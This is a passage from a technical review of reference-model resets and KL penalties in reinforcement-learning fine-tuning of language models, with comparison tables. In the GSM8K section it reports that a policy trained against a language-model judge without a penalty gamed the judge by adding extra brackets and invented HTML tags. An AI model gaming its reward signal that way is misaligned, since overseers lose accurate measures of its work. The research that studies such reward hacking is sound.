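The change from the first run to the second is the cleanest comparison. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive programming dropped sharply. After a reset, training with the same settings continued to improve the model. The reset therefore worked, but it replaced the reference and cleared the optimiser together, and no run did only one of the two, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The optimiser could equally have caused the sudden drop, because a penalty that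 had come to dominate should slow learning or gradually pull the policy back towards the reference.

It's also surprising that the penalty could dominate, because β was only 0.0001. The way the software estimates KL divergence may be responsible. For each sampled token, the estimate is

ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π

This estimate is correct on average, but a single token can produce a huge value. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.01% and the reference gives 90%, ρ is 9,000 and the penalty is 0.9, about the size of a typical advantage in GRPO. Such tokens become more likely as the policy moves away from its reference, and a reset sets every ρ back to about 1. A smaller β or a less volatile estimate might also have prevented the problem, but the experiments didn't compare these with resets.

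### Do resets beat a weaker penalty?

Ackermann and colleagues did make the comparison with a smaller β. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. That judge labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, which they used to train a proxy reward model for each policy. They then ran GRPO with a fixed KL penalty or with resets, usually every 200 steps, and tuned β separately for each. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the model's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

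| Model | Supervised model | Fixed KL penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With resets, the smaller Pythia model outperformed the larger one trained with a fixed reference. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing from resets, perhaps because it was already at 82% and had less room to improve.

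The best values of β differed as the β/n rule predicts. For Pythia 1B, the search covered 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. In one pair of runs, Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.06 with a fixed reference and β = 0.3 with resets. At step 1,200, after five resets, the two runs had about the same total penalty and proxy reward. But the gold reward was clearly higher with resets, and a weaker total penalty can't explain that difference.

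Two further tests on Pythia 1B support the same conclusion. In the first, no fixed β matched the resets at any distance from the starting model. In the second, the researchers kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in the i-th period, which gives the same exact optimum as resetting every time. This schedule did noticeably better than a constant β but worse than resets. Part of the benefit therefore came from starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it, which a team can do without moving the reference, while the rest depended on measuring distance from the latest policy.

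The results on AlpacaFarm were much weaker. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers, and the researchers used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it. They repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting from different supervised and reward models.

| Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
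| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B, first repetition | – | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 1.5B, second repetition | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 1.5B, third repetition | – | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets beat the fixed penalty in only two of the five comparisons, and one of those wins was by half a point. Early stopping may explain some of the contrast with summarisation. If resets help mainly by postponing overoptimisation, a team that stops training before performance declines has less to gain from them.

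Resets also require more computation. On the summarisation task, longer intervals between resets gave a better trade-off between gold reward and distance from the starting model, but required many more gradient steps, and an interval of 400 steps took too much computation. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' requirement that each round come close to its target before the reference moves. They point out that many training recipes take only one to four gradient steps on a batch, which may be too few for the theory to apply.

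### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the flat regions mentioned earlier. Their argument contrasts flat maxima of the reward with sharp ones, where small changes to the model lower the reward a lot. It has three steps:

1. Training that keeps the gradient small favours flat maxima.
2. At a flat maximum, similar responses rarely receive very different proxy rewards.
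3. If the true reward changes smoothly, a large difference in proxy reward between similar responses must be an error.

The third step gives a formula. Take pairs of responses no further than δ apart, and suppose the true reward can differ by at most Lδ within such a pair. If a fraction P of the policy's pairs are this close but differ by more than K in proxy reward, with K above Lδ, then the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

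2·[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]²·P

For example, with K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

Their measurements on Pythia 1B fit this account. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply while the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the policy's own summaries all fell. The same reward model was therefore more accurate at the start of the next period, because the policy was now writing in a different region.

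They also tested the explanation by removing the KL penalty and subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient from the objective. This gradient regularisation beat the fixed penalty in all five AlpacaFarm comparisons and beat resets in four. These results support the claim that flatness is useful, but they don't prove that flatness is why resets work.

The theory has substantial gaps. The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy is a Gaussian distribution over them, but text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the true reward isn't smooth. The inequality also shows only that sharp maxima imply an inaccurate reward model, not that flat maxima imply an accurate one. For example, a reward model that adds a little reward for every extra sentence has a smooth, consistent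 error, which a policy could exploit from a flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularisation could even encourage such exploitation, but they didn't observe it.

One of their own results fits the explanation poorly. On AlpacaFarm, resets did best in the repetition with the most accurate reward model, which had the fewest errors to exploit. If resets worked mainly by steering the policy away from those errors, their advantage should have been largest with a weak reward model, as it was for gradient regularisation.

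### What happens without a penalty

In the AlpacaFarm runs, training without a KL penalty barely improved the two smaller models, and the largest scored 8.6 points lower than it did with the fixed penalty. So even where resets did little, a KL penalty helped when training used a learned reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues found that this depends on the source of the reward. They trained two Qwen models on GSM8K math problems. In one condition, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with access to the correct answer graded the response from 1 to 5. Both conditions also rewarded formatting. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems.

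| Reward for correctness | Model | Before training | No penalty | Fixed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one's. When a language model judged them, training without a penalty destroyed the larger model's ability, while the fixed penalty let it improve by 18 points. Without the penalty, the policy learned to raise its scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers didn't tune β for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have reduced the smaller model's accuracy less. They also didn't try resets here, so we don't know whether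 a moving reference would have prevented the larger model's collapse.

### Partial resets

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a middle option between never moving the reference and replacing it completely. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a running average of the policy's parameters. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and starts a new average from the original model. An ordinary reference reset leaves the policy's drift in place and measures later drift from the current policy, while Elastic Reset reverses some of the drift because the average lags behind the policy and includes the original model.

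Including the original model in the average limits how far the policy drifts. Suppose the original model has a weight of 20% at the end of every period, so each reset keeps 80% of the distance the policy had already moved. If training keeps moving in one direction, and the average also picks up 80% of some new distance c in every period, the distance after each reset levels off at 4c. With ordinary resets there is no such limit. This calculation applies to distance in parameters, which corresponds only roughly to KL divergence.

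WARP, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines both ideas. Its KL penalty uses a running average of the policy as the reference, so the reference lags behind the policy. Each round trains several policies separately this way, merges their parameters, and then moves the merged model part of the way back to the model the round started from. The next round starts from the result. The policy can therefore drift over many rounds, but each round undoes part of its latest movement.

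Other designs change when the reference moves or what the frozen model is used for. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath, a 2024 project that introduced GRPO, resets the reference when it retrains the reward model. That timing fits the earlier results on retraining, because the new reward model has just learned from responses near the new reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes AAPO, which drops the KL penalty but keeps the original model as a benchmark. AAPO takes the amount by which a response outscores one from the original model, caps it, and adds it to the response's advantage. This gives the policy a learning signal even when all its sampled responses earn the same reward, but it doesn't hold the policy near the original model.

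### What recent training recipes do

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ in their use of the KL term, and the differences follow the type of reward fairly closely. The descriptions below come from Huang and colleagues, Ackermann and colleagues, and *Scaling Up RL*.

| Recipe | KL penalty | Reference | Type of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Dropped | None | Reasoning with checkable answers |
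| GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 | Dropped | None | Tasks with rule-based rewards |
| ProRL | Kept, with a very small β | Reset when progress stalls | Reasoning with checkable answers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kept | Reset periodically | Reasoning |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Built into a squared loss | Current policy, every round | Reasoning |
| Classic RLHF | Kept | Usually the starting model | Learned reward model |

The survey by Wang and colleagues describes two more methods without a KL term, Lite PPO and Reinforce-Rej, and one with a KL term, REINFORCE++. Some methods in each group use PPO-style clipping, so methods without a KL penalty may still limit each update, though imperfectly. Kimi's loss also limits only individual updates, so listing Kimi K2 among the models that "keep" the KL penalty can wrongly suggest that it is anchored to the starting model.

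Developers who drop the KL term argue that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. A program that checks answers also stays accurate however far the policy moves, which removes the main reason for a fixed reference. But *Scaling Up RL* says this argument often concerns base models with no fine-tuning. NVIDIA started with a model that could already reason coherently and found that even a β of 0.0001 slowed the loss of variety. DAPO's changes to clipping had a similar effect without a reference, and the final recipe used both.

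Dropping the penalty can be harmful even when the reward is perfectly accurate. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) ran small tests in which a two-layer network had to reverse a string of binary symbols and earned a reward only if every symbol was right. Removing GRPO's KL penalty raised the failure rate from 14.5% to 66.6% on seven-symbol strings and from 27.6% to 92.5% on eight-symbol strings. Without the penalty, the network learned almost nothing on longer strings.

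Kaddour's method has no penalty toward the starting model. For each group of sampled responses, it multiplies their current probabilities by the exponential of their standardised scores and trains the policy to match the result, which amounts to resetting the reference before every batch. The method failed on 7.4% of ten-symbol strings. When Kaddour removed the previous policy from the target, leaving only the scores, the failure rate rose to more than 99%. For rare, all-or-nothing rewards like these, a reference that moves with every batch was enough to make learning stable.
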